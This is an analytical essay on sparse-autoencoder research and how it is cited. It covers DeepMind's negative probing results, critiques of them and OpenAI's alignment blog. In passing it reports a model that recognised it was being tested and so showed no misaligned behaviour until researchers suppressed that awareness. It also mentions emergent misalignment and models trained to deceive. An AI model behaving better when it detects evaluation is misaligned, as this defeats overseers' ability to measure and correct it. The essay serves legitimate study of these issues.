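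SAEs did reveal a flaw in the datasets, a use the team had not set out to test. One of the latents that best separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones was a latent for question marks, because the harmless dataset contained questions while every harmful example was an instruction. A probe could have scored well by detecting questions, and would then have failed on harmful requests phrased as questions.

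Before running the comparison, the team rewrote the data to remove this and similar differences, such as the closing brackets. The cleaning also helped the dense probes, so the final result understates what the SAEs contributed. Smith and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that without the cleaning the dense probes would "presumably" have learned the same false cues. They don't report measuring how much worse the dense probes would have been.

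It is less clear whether the team needed SAEs to find the flaw. Smith and colleagues write in one place that they might never have noticed it with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand, and in another that they could plausibly have found it by other means given more time. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) give the second view some support in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where they got similar results on spurious patterns and poor-quality datasets with simple methods that don't involve SAEs. One such method, which Smith and colleagues describe, is to run a linear probe over a large body of text and read the passages that score highest.

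This use is still practical because the flaw was in the data, not in Gemma. A researcher could look for such flaws with an SAE on a small open model before training a probe on a larger one. This also fits the distinction Nanda later drew in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, that SAEs are good at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of, but simpler tools work better once a researcher knows which concept to look for.

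### What the authors concluded

Smith and colleagues called the probing results "disheartening but not enough to pivot on their own". They moved away from SAE research also because other projects had found negative results when using SAEs for probing, steering and making a model forget dangerous knowledge. Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that linear probes also beat SAE probes at detecting deception. The known successes mostly involved narrow or contrived tasks with simple concepts, such as whether a piece of text is a regular expression (a pattern used to search text). Smith and colleagues argue that if current SAEs were a big step forward, convincing cases where they outperform other methods should be easier to find.

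The evidence from other groups is less independent than it looks, though. Rajamanoharan and Nanda co-wrote both the March 2025 update and its closest parallel, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues, which the International Conference on Machine Learning accepted. That study still adds a lot of evidence because it covers far more datasets. A team at Anthropic had found a slight advantage for SAE probes in detecting requests for help with biological weapons and similar misuse. Its probe took each latent's highest activation anywhere in the prompt, which helps when the evidence is spread out. Smith and colleagues tried the same method and gained little from it. They suspect that Gemma's information about harmfulness was already concentrated at the marker that ends the user's message, where a probe could read all of it.

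The authors also limited their conclusions in several ways:

- They would not extrapolate with confidence to all comparisons of probes and SAEs on unfamiliar data.
- They were not giving up on SAEs and did not think other people should. SAEs would stay among their tools, and the team was particularly hopeful about using them to debug puzzling behaviour in models.
- They thought future SAE work should spend less effort on small gains in accuracy at a given sparsity and more on the faults that hold SAEs back. They considered Matryoshka SAEs an encouraging example.
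- They offered the view that the field had over-invested in SAEs as speculation.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post of 3 March 2025 on the parallel study, takes much the same position. The researchers think it is reasonable to keep working on a more ambitious version of SAEs, but want people to distinguish that from believing that current SAEs are great.

The title's word "deprioritising" is accurate. The team moved its effort to other subjects, including comparisons between models and experiments on models trained to deceive, but said it might return to sparse autoencoders if someone made progress on the core problems.

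### Marks's objection

The most useful criticism came from Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, in an exchange on X that he copied into the comments. The exchange began when Tom McGrath, another interpretability researcher, raised a doubt. He valued SAEs because they learn without labels and so can discover something new. Nanda replied that people had originally also hoped SAEs would represent concepts crisply and break activations down completely, and the team had tested those two hopes.

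Marks disagreed that the experiment tests either of them. He argued that even if an SAE split a model's activations perfectly into understandable latents, a probe on a few of those latents might still not generalise much better than a dense one. In his view, the experiment instead tests whether classifiers generalise better when they rely on a small number of sensible concepts.

Suppose the people who labelled the data judged harmfulness by two hundred considerations, each of which counted for a little, and a perfect SAE had a clean latent for every one. A probe using 20 latents would miss most of what the labellers considered, while a dense probe, which can combine everything in the activations, could pick up all of it. The dense probe would then do better even though the SAE had worked exactly as its makers promised.

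Smith and colleagues had partly conceded this before Marks wrote. They say in the update that in hindsight they are much more confused about whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, and they list four things that could have gone wrong:

1. "Harmful intent" may not reduce to a few basic concepts.
2. It may reduce to a few, but the SAE learned them badly.
3. The SAE may lack some of the concepts it needed.
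4. The SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real ones, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the real ones.

They guessed that several of these applied. Only the second and third clearly count against current SAEs, and better training might fix both. The first is Marks's case, although they added that the method may have a fundamental problem if SAEs can't isolate a concept people need.

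Nanda's reply to Marks was mostly about usefulness. If people justify SAEs on practical grounds, he argued, SAEs should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests. He would have accepted a close second place, but he took a clear gap to mean that the SAE had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a real concept in the model or because the team's SAEs were poor. He added that his own team disagreed about how much weight to give the probing result.

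This defends a different claim from the one Marks attacked. The practical claim still holds, because on this task a method that needs less compute worked better, whatever the reason. Marks's objection mostly undermines the claim that the sparse probes tested crispness and completeness, but it doesn't apply to one result. The dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction still lost 0.04 to 0.05 on unfamiliar data, even though it could use everything the SAE had kept, with no limit on the number of latents. The SAE must therefore have discarded something relevant, which is direct evidence against completeness. Marks later clarified that his argument covered only experiments that use the SAE to restrict a probe to a few latents.

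He also thought the loss should lower people's hopes for interpretability as a whole more than for SAEs in particular. He argued that a linear probe is no more an interpretability method than any other classifier unless someone studies the direction it finds. Conmy, one of the update's authors, mostly agreed. He had lowered his expectations of interpretability more broadly, but still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

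Marks would consider it a fair test to have a person look at the latents and decide which ones a classifier may use. He and his co-authors had done this with a classifier that reads short biographies and had learned to rely on gender. They removed the latents that looked related to gender, which required no data labelled by gender. Someone later found that deleting gendered words also works well. Marks admits this makes his result less impressive, but he still thinks the general approach is promising when labels are impossible to get.

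Another commenter proposed testing whether SAEs can predict the model's behaviour, for example whether it is about to refuse. The dataset's definition of harm may differ slightly from whatever concept the model uses. A dense probe will learn the dataset's definition because it is trained on those labels, but the model's concept is the one that would explain its behaviour. Predicting behaviour therefore seems a better test of what SAEs are for than classifying prompts by the dataset's labels.

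Researchers have since tested SAEs more directly, on synthetic data whose true features are known. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) reports that SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. This is much more direct evidence about completeness than any probing result, and it counts against SAEs. However, real activations may be easier or harder to decompose than synthetic data.

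### Why the update is easy to misread

In his reply to Marks, Nanda wrote that it was "kinda awkward" to announce his overall change of view together with research that was only one factor in it. He added that the research was the more emotionally salient of the two.

Nanda's list of forum posts dates the update to 26 March 2025 and gives the main part of its title as *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. Readers will probably assume from this title that the negative results caused the team to deprioritise the research. The sentence that corrects this assumption comes after the summary and the main results. The opening summary does attribute the decision to "this and parallel work", but the only experiment it describes is the team's own.

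A hurried reader may therefore think the experiment was strong enough to change a leading lab's research plans, though the team said it wasn't, or take the change of plans as proof that SAEs don't work. The experiment tested one model on one task, and other people can repeat it. The decision was a judgement based on several projects, the team's experience with SAEs and its opinion of what else it could be doing. Someone could accept either one and reject the other, as Marks did when he thanked the team for running the experiments but disputed what they showed.

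The status label doesn't help separate them, because "not a good fit for a paper" applies equally to both. The words "Progress Update" appear in brackets at the end of the title, where an author shortening it would naturally cut. Some readers still had no trouble separating them. The forum's curators promoted the post partly because it reported negative results, explained a deeper change of view and seemed well calibrated about how far that change should go.

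Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) also reports disappointing results for SAE latents, but without announcing a change of strategy. The researchers took 29 latents related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet, turned each one up and down, and measured the effect on tests of bias and general knowledge. Moderate steering, with a strength between −5 and 5, did little harm to the model's abilities, and two latents related to neutrality and balance reduced bias in all nine categories tested. But steering often had effects that were hard to predict from a latent's description. Over the same range, turning up a latent for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The researchers say near the top that the results are mixed, and they call their findings preliminary in both the introduction and the conclusion. They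 also warn that they studied only 29 latents out of millions, and that in a limited trial ordinary prompting had effects about as targeted as steering. However, the suggested citation at the bottom of the page, which lists sixteen authors and the full title, doesn't include the word "preliminary" or "mixed".

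## How the DeepMind negative results were cited

A citation of the March 2025 post may refer to the experiment, in which probes built on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) performed worse than ordinary linear probes, or to the team's decision to do less SAE research. Some writers also use the post to support a verdict on interpretability as a whole, which goes further than Smith and colleagues did. At their broadest, they judged that SAEs and the techniques built on them, including crosscoders, probably wouldn't transform the field soon and "plausibly never will". That judgement doesn't cover linear probes, which they recommended as a way to monitor advanced models for unsafe behaviour using little compute.

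A citation of the decision falls outside the third check, but it can still be wrong about what the team decided, or why.

### Two copies of one essay

Seven weeks after the post, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argued in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* for scaling back mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a model's inner workings piece by piece. AI Frontiers, an AI commentary site, published the essay on its site and in its newsletter. Both copies are dated 15 May 2025, but their first sentences differ.

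In the newsletter, Google DeepMind "announced it was deprioritizing its work on mechanistic interpretability". In the website copy, AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers announced that they were deprioritising "work on sparse autoencoders, their leading approach to mechanistic interpretability".

The newsletter sentence was wrong, because the team's new subjects, such as comparing models and studying models trained to deceive, were still interpretability research. Hendrycks and Hiscott open the essay by contrasting DeepMind's announcement with an April essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who wanted more work on interpretability and hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. The error sharpened this contrast by making one leading lab seem to be leaving a field that another is counting on, when the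 website describes one team putting less effort into one method.

Further down, both copies have a paragraph that describes SAEs as the field DeepMind had recently deprioritised, so a careful newsletter reader would notice that it doesn't fit the opening. The same paragraph mentions the experiment and its task, detecting harmful intent in what users type. This earns half a mark on the third check, because readers learn that the test was narrow but not that it used a single model or that the team thought the result too weak to justify the change of plans by itself.

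Neither copy has a correction note, and it is unknown which wording came first, but the newsletter's is more likely. The two texts are nearly identical apart from picture captions, so somebody probably changed this sentence on purpose, and people usually edit a sentence like this to make it more accurate. A web page is also easier to change than a sent email. However, an editor may have simplified the sentence for the newsletter, since "sparse autoencoders" means little to most readers. If the website wording was a correction, people who had read the email got no notice of it.

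The essay's verdict on the field also rests on other evidence. Hendrycks and Hiscott discuss two older techniques for explaining image classifiers, a neuron in the language model BERT whose apparent meaning vanished when researchers switched datasets, and a 2023 DeepMind study that took months to explain part of one behaviour in a 70-billion-parameter model. They also argue that a model's weights take up terabytes while a person can only work with an explanation of perhaps a paragraph, which will leave out the unusual cases where safety problems tend to arise. They conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent" and that people should plan as if mechanistic interpretability won't work. The post is reasonable evidence for this as one example among several.

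### What research papers took from the post

Peng and colleagues cite the post twice, but not for its experiment. Their introduction describes two large evaluations in which SAEs lost to simple methods, then reports that the DeepMind team deprioritised SAE research "in response to this research". One evaluation, by Kantamneni and colleagues, covers 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. The other, AxBench, tests SAEs on detecting 500 concepts and on steering a model towards a chosen one. In the post, Smith and colleagues mention both evaluations, but they give "this and parallel work" as their reason, and "this" is their own experiment. Peng and colleagues leave out that experiment, which makes the decision look like a reaction to outside evidence. Two of the post's authors also worked on the 113-task study, so even that evidence was not entirely from outside.

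The omission is a pity, because the experiment fits Peng and colleagues' argument well. They think SAEs do badly when the researcher already knows the concept ("does this text mention dogs?") and well when the task is to find out which concepts matter. In their best example of the second kind, researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of news headlines, picked out the latents that predicted engagement, and had a language model describe each one. This gave more statistically significant hypotheses than methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

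Unreliable latents do less damage when SAEs are used to generate hypotheses. If someone uses an SAE to form the hypothesis that headlines about protest get more clicks, they can label the headlines for protest directly and test it without the SAE. When a latent is used as a detector, there is no such separate test, so every mistake it makes is a mistake in the result.

The DeepMind project involved both known and unknown concepts. SAEs underperformed at detecting harmful requests, a known concept, but they uncovered formatting differences between the training datasets that nobody had been looking for, such as prompts that ended in brackets. The second result also shows a weakness in the argument, because Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws with simple methods. Peng and colleagues don't claim that the distinction is absolute. They cite some recent successes with known concepts and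 acknowledge the view that the most important problems involve known concepts. That view is strongest in AI safety, where people want to detect things they can already name, such as deception.

Korznikov and colleagues, in February 2026, cite the post three times, each time for its experiment and alongside AxBench, a full paper from the International Conference on Machine Learning. Their introduction mentions "recent negative results on downstream applications". In a table of documented limitations, they write that SAEs underperform on downstream tasks and that other approaches often do better. These sentences fail the third check because they turn a result from one task on one model into a general statement in the present tense. The statement is more defensible as a summary of everything published by then, since AxBench supports it too. But a reader can't tell from the shared citation that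 one of the two sources is an informal post whose authors warned against generalising from it.

Both reference entries keep the words "progress update" from the end of the title, so the post passes the second check in both papers. The crosscoder note and most citations of the sleeper-agent note fail it. Korznikov and colleagues also keep the name of the lab and add a link to the forum, while Peng and colleagues drop the reference to Google DeepMind and give no venue or web address.

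*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) and *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) cite the full study by Kantamneni and colleagues, rather than the post, for the weakness of SAEs against simpler probes. The study is the better source for that claim because it covers far more tasks and has been reviewed. Kantamneni and colleagues also say they can't rule out SAEs being useful for other things.

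The most careful later statement about the experiment comes from DeepMind's own team. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay from late 2025, recalls the prediction that SAE probes would generalise better to unfamiliar data and concludes that it "by and large seems to have been false". That hedge roughly matches the strength of the evidence. Nanda, who co-wrote the essay, was blunter in his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, where he said that on known concepts SAEs "just lost to dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes". People who quote the talk will therefore repeat a less qualified claim than those who quote the essay.

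### Later tests of SAEs

Korznikov and colleagues also ran new tests, which tell us more about SAEs than their citations do. In the first, they built artificial activations from features they had chosen:

1. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. These were the true features.
2. For each sample they switched on about 20 features, gave each a random strength and added them up.
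3. They trained four kinds of SAE on the results, each with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time, so the SAEs started with the right settings.
4. They checked how many true features had a decoder vector pointing in nearly the same direction.

In the more realistic version, where some features were far more common than others, every SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. But JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common, while TopK recovered 43%. The 9% in the previous section is therefore the upper end of the range for three of the four types. When all the features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and BatchTopK found 3 out of 3,200, so the type of SAE matters a lot in this setting. It mattered less on real activations, where TopK had no such advantage.

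For the real activations, they compared trained SAEs with versions in which training could change an important part little or not at all. One version fixed the decoder vectors at random directions, another kept them close to their random starting points, and a third fixed the encoder's weights at random. If the usual scores measure what an SAE has learned, these versions should do much worse. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing score is the accuracy of a classifier that uses a single latent, and guessing would give 0.5. The editing test checks whether changing latents can make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its answer about which language Parisians speak.

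| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

In their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues write that the random versions match trained SAEs, scoring 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. But the 0.69 and 0.73 come from different random versions. The one that edits as well as a trained SAE is worse at probing, and the one that comes closest at probing is much worse at editing. Their appendix also reports that trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, so "match" is too strong. The smaller claim, that a high score isn't proof that an SAE has found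 meaningful features, is well supported. They describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

Chanin's audit of *SAEBench*, the benchmark behind the probing and editing scores, also supports the smaller claim. He ran the same tests several times on a single SAE with different random seeds to work out how far apart two scores must be for the difference to be meaningful. For single-latent probing the threshold was 0.035, larger than the gap of 0.029 between the trained SAE and the best random version, though Korznikov and colleagues averaged three runs, which reduces the noise. He also followed SAEs through training and found that two measures can get worse during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He recommends dropping both. One of them, spurious correlation removal, builds on the technique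 that Marks and his co-authors used to remove gender from a classifier of biographies.

The most reliable test in the audit was a version of Kantamneni and colleagues' 113-dataset probing suite. This slightly strengthens the case for the negative results, because the study most like the DeepMind experiment used the most reliable test available. But even this test had trouble distinguishing variants of one kind of SAE. Only 7 of 34 measures could distinguish four similar Matryoshka SAEs with any confidence, and four of those seven only measured how well the SAE copies its input. A small improvement reported from a single run may therefore be due to chance.

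Barin-Pacela and colleagues looked for the cause of the failures on unfamiliar data. They tested new combinations of familiar concepts. For example, training might include concepts A and B together and B and C together, but A and C together only in the test. An SAE's encoder picks the active latents in one quick pass learned from the training data, so new combinations could lead it to pick the wrong ones. An older algorithm called FISTA instead takes a list of decoder vectors and runs a new search for the best few latents for every input.

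On artificial data, FISTA recovered the right concepts almost perfectly when it had the true directions. With the SAE's decoder vectors it did little better than the SAE itself, so the main fault was in the directions the SAE had learned. Smith and colleagues had suggested, as one possible explanation of their result, that the concept is in the model but the SAE is bad at learning it. On real activations from Gemma 2 2B, FISTA with directions learned by a classical method beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. Barin-Pacela and colleagues claim to beat probes on the raw activations only for Pythia-70M, a much smaller model. They also report that both approaches learn poor directions when the number of concepts gets large, and a large language model presumably has very many.

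Their theory suggests that linear probes should struggle too. They calculate that with a million possible concepts and 100 active at once, a method like FISTA needs about 920 dimensions to recover the concepts, while a linear method needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,096. Yet the dense linear probe in the DeepMind experiment was nearly perfect on unfamiliar jailbreaks. Detecting one broad property is easier than recovering every concept, and the new jailbreaks may not have been new combinations of concepts in the sense the theory requires.

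The same arithmetic is some reason for caution about the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues. It gives about 101 dimensions for 3,200 features with 20 active, and their space had 100. It assumes the directions are already known, so it doesn't measure how hard they are to learn, but the test was probably close to the limit of what any method could solve. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, though nobody knows how many features share them.

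### What DeepMind did next

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a successor to the collection of SAEs that the team had tested. The release is consistent with the team's promise in the post that SAEs would stay in the toolkit, and it is hard to reconcile with the newsletter's account.

The team also gave up trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. It announced this in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Nanda said in his talk of 1 December 2025 he had published the day before. The team now picks problems that bear on safety and measures its progress with a *proxy task*, something testable today that stands in for the real goal. It thinks its SAE work shows why this matters. For much of 2024 it had tried to make SAEs copy activations more accurately at a given sparsity, without knowing how accurate they had to be to be useful. It learned far more once it tried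 to use them for something.

The essay's main example is from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% for misaligned behaviour on the company's existing tests, which seemed too good to be true. The model had become better at detecting when it was being tested. Researchers calculated the difference between its activations on prompts about being in a test and on prompts about talking to a real user, then subtracted that difference while the model ran. The rate of misalignment rose to about 8%. In his talk, Nanda pointed out that this method was simple compared with the field's usual ambitions.

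### Whether the broad reading came true

By the end of 2025, the newsletter sentence was closer to the truth than it had been in May. The team said its new approach was not really mechanistic interpretability but something broader. The change had started before the essay. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, introduced him as someone who thought the most ambitious vision of the field was "probably dead". A commenter on the essay linked to the piece by Hendrycks and Hiscott and called the outcome "entirely foreseeable". The commenter, probably Hendrycks judging by the earlier work they mention, also thanked Nanda for being open about it, saying that most people pivot quietly.

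Hendrycks and Hiscott deserve some credit because they had also recommended an alternative that starts from patterns of activity across many neurons, and the method that worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is close to it. A linear probe is also close to that alternative, so the DeepMind experiment supported their proposal as well as their criticism, although they only used it for the criticism.

Their larger claim, that returns are "roughly nonexistent", held up less well. The DeepMind team was disappointed with the ambitious programme but reported real partial progress with practical uses in safety, and it explicitly did not claim that ambitious work was useless or should stop. The later tests are also nearly all about SAEs. If SAEs recover few true features, that is a serious problem for SAEs and crosscoders, but it is little evidence about steering or linear probes.

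A team's change of direction also doesn't prove the old direction was hopeless. Another commenter argued that choosing research by its expected usefulness steers people away from important discoveries, since nobody could have explained in advance what Newton's or Darwin's work would be good for. A third replied that most progress comes from incremental work. DeepMind's choice can't settle that dispute, because it partly reflects what the team thinks it is good at and how soon it expects powerful AI.

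The newsletter sentence is still unfair as a citation because it reported an announcement that Google DeepMind had not made. Anyone who followed it to the post in May 2025 would have found a team planning more interpretability research. Hendrycks and Hiscott could have written that DeepMind's results made them doubt the whole field and that they expected its researchers to come to agree, which would have been a fairly good forecast.

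## OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog

OpenAI opened its Alignment Research Blog on 1 December 2025. One of the two technical posts at launch relied on sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a method that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a lower priority that spring.

In *Announcing*, Naomi Bashkansky, who had joined OpenAI's alignment team in January, gave a personal account of why the company started the blog. OpenAI was doing more safety research than Bashkansky had expected, but there wasn't really a good place to publish it. The work was often too short or informal for OpenAI's main blog, and most of the company's researchers weren't on LessWrong, a forum where people in the field discuss unfinished work.

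This differs a little from the official explanation, that the blog is for ideas too early, too narrow or too fast-moving for a full paper. A short, informal post can report a finished experiment, so a post's style doesn't show whether its evidence is early or narrow.

### The lab notebook and the promise of rigour

In the opening post, OpenAI compares the blog to a lab notebook and says it will include ideas its researchers are still exploring. It also promises that the posts, though not full papers, will be "rigorous research contributions".

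Unlike a real lab notebook, which records every experiment in order, including the ones that failed, the blog contains only what researchers choose to post. If ten people each try an idea and only the one whose idea worked writes it up, that result is more likely to be luck than it looks. OpenAI says the blog will publish work that would otherwise have stayed private, which should help, but it doesn't commit to publishing failures. It also doesn't mention an editor or internal review, so "rigorous" is a promise that the authors will work carefully, with no stated way to check it.

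The two promises are compatible if rigour means doing a small experiment carefully and the notebook comparison is about how far to generalise the result. A sensible default for a single post is to believe that the authors did what they describe and got the numbers they report, but not to assume that the finding holds for other models or that they have ruled out simpler explanations. Even a correct result may be out of date within months if the subject is moving fast. The reader has to work out from each post which of the three reasons kept it from becoming a paper.

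OpenAI also wants early posts to attract feedback, and the opening post soon did. It begins by describing research on how to safely build increasingly capable AI, particularly AI capable of recursive self-improvement (RSI), meaning AI that improves its own successors. A LessWrong commenter was sad to see this stated as the bottom line, having hoped that the safety team would investigate whether RSI can be safe at all, and argue against it if not. An OpenAI employee replied that the company should not build it if it can't do so safely, and that the authors had updated the post. The post has a footnote quoting an earlier company statement that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them, but nothing on the page shows that the authors added it after a complaint.

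An OpenAI safety researcher also defended the company's approach in the thread. The researcher argued that researchers can gather evidence on whether one particular path to RSI looks safe so far, and that this is the best way to learn whether any path is safe, but admitted that this approach is riskier than settling the question beforehand.

### How forum readers compared the labs' blogs

The commenter who welcomed OpenAI's blog as a copy of Anthropic's also compared it with the Google DeepMind alignment team's existing blog on Medium. In the commenter's view, DeepMind's blog was aimed at laypeople and mostly announced papers as they came out.

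The DeepMind researcher who replied disagreed about the audience, saying the blog was for safety researchers with too little time to read a full paper. The researcher pointed out that one post explained scheming (an AI secretly pursuing its own aims) in a single sentence before discussing research on it, which would never work for laypeople. The commenter admitted that the impression came almost entirely from one paper. After hearing the researcher's objection to separate company sites, the commenter also withdrew the suggestion that DeepMind start one, agreeing that such sites mainly benefit the company rather than readers.

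Another reader asked OpenAI to copy its posts to the forums, and Bashkansky promised to arrange it. This partly answers the DeepMind researcher's objection, since critics can reply under a forum copy, but people who read the post on OpenAI's site won't see the replies.

### Finding the latents behind bad behaviour

In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, one of the launch posts, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) looked for the SAE latents that cause a model to misbehave. They started from *emergent misalignment*, Betley and colleagues' finding that training a model on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave on unrelated subjects.

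In an earlier full paper, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI had compared a model before and after such training. They picked the latents whose activations had changed most, then steered the model with each one to see whether its behaviour changed. This method requires two closely related models, and the latents that change most may not cause the behaviour.

The new method finds candidate latents with one model:

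1. Take prompts that sometimes produce a bad answer and sometimes a good one, and collect pairs of bad and good answers to the same prompt.
2. For each latent, estimate how much less likely the bad answer would have been if the latent had stayed at its average level.
3. Do the same for the good answer and subtract.
4. Average the differences over all the pairs and keep the 100 latents with the highest scores.

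To do the second step exactly, the researchers would have to run the model separately for each latent, and they typically use an SAE with two million. They use an approximation called *attribution* instead. For latent $i$ at token $t$ of the prompt, it is

$$\delta_{i,t} = -(g_t \cdot d_i)\,\big((x_t - \bar{x}) \cdot d_i\big)$$

where $x_t$ is the list of activations, $\bar{x}$ is its average over many prompts and $d_i$ is the latent's decoder vector. The gradient $g_t$ measures how a small change in the activations would change the loss, which is high when the answer is unlikely. The same gradient serves for every latent, which makes the method cheap.

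Suppose the activations have a strength of 4 along a latent's direction, the average is 1, and the gradient along that direction is −0.5. The attribution is −0.5 × (1 − 4) = 1.5, so returning the latent to its average would raise the loss by about 1.5 and make the bad answer less likely. A latent with a gradient of −2 that is already at its average scores 0. Increasing it would make the bad answer more likely, but it isn't contributing to this one. If the latent that scored 1.5 for the bad answer also scores 1.4 for the good one, the difference is only 0.1, and the latent probably has more to do with the subject of the prompt than with misbehaviour.

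Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested attribution on two models, one trained to give inaccurate health information (35 pairs of answers) and one that sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't (148 pairs). They steered with each of the 100 chosen latents and had GPT-5 grade the new answers. In both cases, more of the latents chosen by attribution could push behaviour in either direction than the 100 chosen by the older method of comparing activations, and their average effect was larger.

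The same latent ranked first in both cases. It was most active on heated political commentary, and turning it up produced violent, extreme rhetoric, so the researchers called it the "provocative" feature. Turning it up in well-behaved models increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, more than any other latent they tested. The 53% is presumably in percentage points, since the steered model had shown no misaligned behaviour before.

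The researchers acknowledge that attribution is a decent approximation only if the gradient stays roughly constant between a latent's actual level and its average. More accurate versions exist, but they used the simplest. They also suggest, but did not test, that the older method would do even worse after broader training.

Two further doubts matter more for anyone who wants to cite the result. First, the post compares its two lists of SAE latents with each other and with random latents, but not with a direction found without an SAE, which is the obvious comparison after DeepMind's negative results. Second, the percentages for the provocative latent are weaker evidence than they look. Steering almost any model towards violent rhetoric would probably make it seem misaligned to a judge, so the increase doesn't show that this latent caused the original misbehaviour. The attribution score is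 more relevant to that question, but it is an approximation.

The status label appears only on the blog's front page, not on the post itself, so the post partly passes the first check. Dupre la Tour and Mossing provide a reference entry for others to copy, which names the "OpenAI Alignment Research Blog". An author who uses it will tell readers that the source is a blog, but not that the work may be early.

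*Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* continues the work of Wang and colleagues. The OpenAI researchers looked at latents that became less active after training on bad advice, and found several for helpful-assistant personas that were causally linked to good behaviour. An early version of these experiments appears in an appendix added to the paper by Wang and colleagues, but the blog post gives more detail, so someone who assumes that a paper is always the better source would cite the rougher account.

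### Predicting rare failures from public conversations

Like Anthropic's alignment blog, OpenAI's publishes very different kinds of work in one format, as its 2026 posts show. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, describes a simple way for reasoning models to detect and diagnose unexpected misbehaviour from how users respond. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* addresses the hypothesis, which Tice and colleagues had investigated, that models learn to misbehave from reading about misbehaving AI. In another post, OpenAI released datasets and code for measuring how well a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

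One of these posts is about estimating how often a released model will fail, which is hard because a serious failure may occur only once in tens of thousands of replies. OpenAI compared the rates of undesirable behaviour on WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, with the rates in its own production data, using the same full set of safety systems for both. Across several models, the WildChat rates were "surprisingly predictive" of the production rates, for kinds of failure whose frequencies spanned four orders of magnitude.

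The lowest rate they could estimate was 0.001%, which corresponds to one failure in 100,000 samples. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ samples is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

The chance of seeing at least one failure is 95% if the true rate is 0.003%, as the researchers point out. It is only 63% if the true rate is 0.001%, so more than a third of such samples would contain no failures. Seeing exactly one failure is compatible with true rates from roughly 0.00003% to 0.006% on a standard 95% interval, so the lowest estimates are very rough.

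The wide range may also make the agreement look better than it is. Over four orders of magnitude, a prediction that is wrong by a factor of three still looks close. Such a prediction can distinguish a common failure from a very rare one, but it can't show whether a new model is slightly worse than the last. To protect users' privacy, OpenAI reports only aggregate rates and statistical comparisons, so outsiders can't check the production figures.

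A full paper from OpenAI tests a way to predict how rates of misbehaviour will change from one model to the next. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers took about 1.3 million real conversations with earlier models and had the new model rewrite the last reply. They tested four models in the GPT-5 series on 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Where the rate changed significantly between models, the method predicted the direction 92% of the time, compared with 54% for standard tests. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its predictions before it could see any data from real use.

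The paper answers a harder question, but its method requires a large store of private conversations, which most outside researchers don't have. The post is still useful because anyone can download WildChat.

OpenAI has also worked on making such evaluations more efficient. The blog's front page describes LASER, a method that combines logistic classifiers (simple models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no answer) with reasoning models to select the data most worth evaluating. The one-sentence description includes no results.

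### Who cites the posts

No research paper in the sample cites either of the two technical posts, and the sample has only one reference to them of any kind. Metacast's *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025), a podcast episode page published the day after the launch, begins its description of the work with "This paper". That fails the third check, but one podcast description doesn't show how researchers treat the blog. The launch post is only ten months old, and researchers interested in emergent misalignment can cite the full paper by Wang and colleagues instead.

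Journalists have used the opening post as a statement of company policy. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* quotes the sentence about wanting AI systems to follow human intent and remain controllable, and says that a post on the blog "declares" this. This is fair, because the sentence is about the company's aims and doesn't depend on evidence.

### "An Alien Mind"

The blog's front page, under the heading "Informal updates from the OpenAI team", also lists *An Alien Mind*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay was published on the company's main website on 6 September. Pachocki (2026) argues that nobody is prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence.

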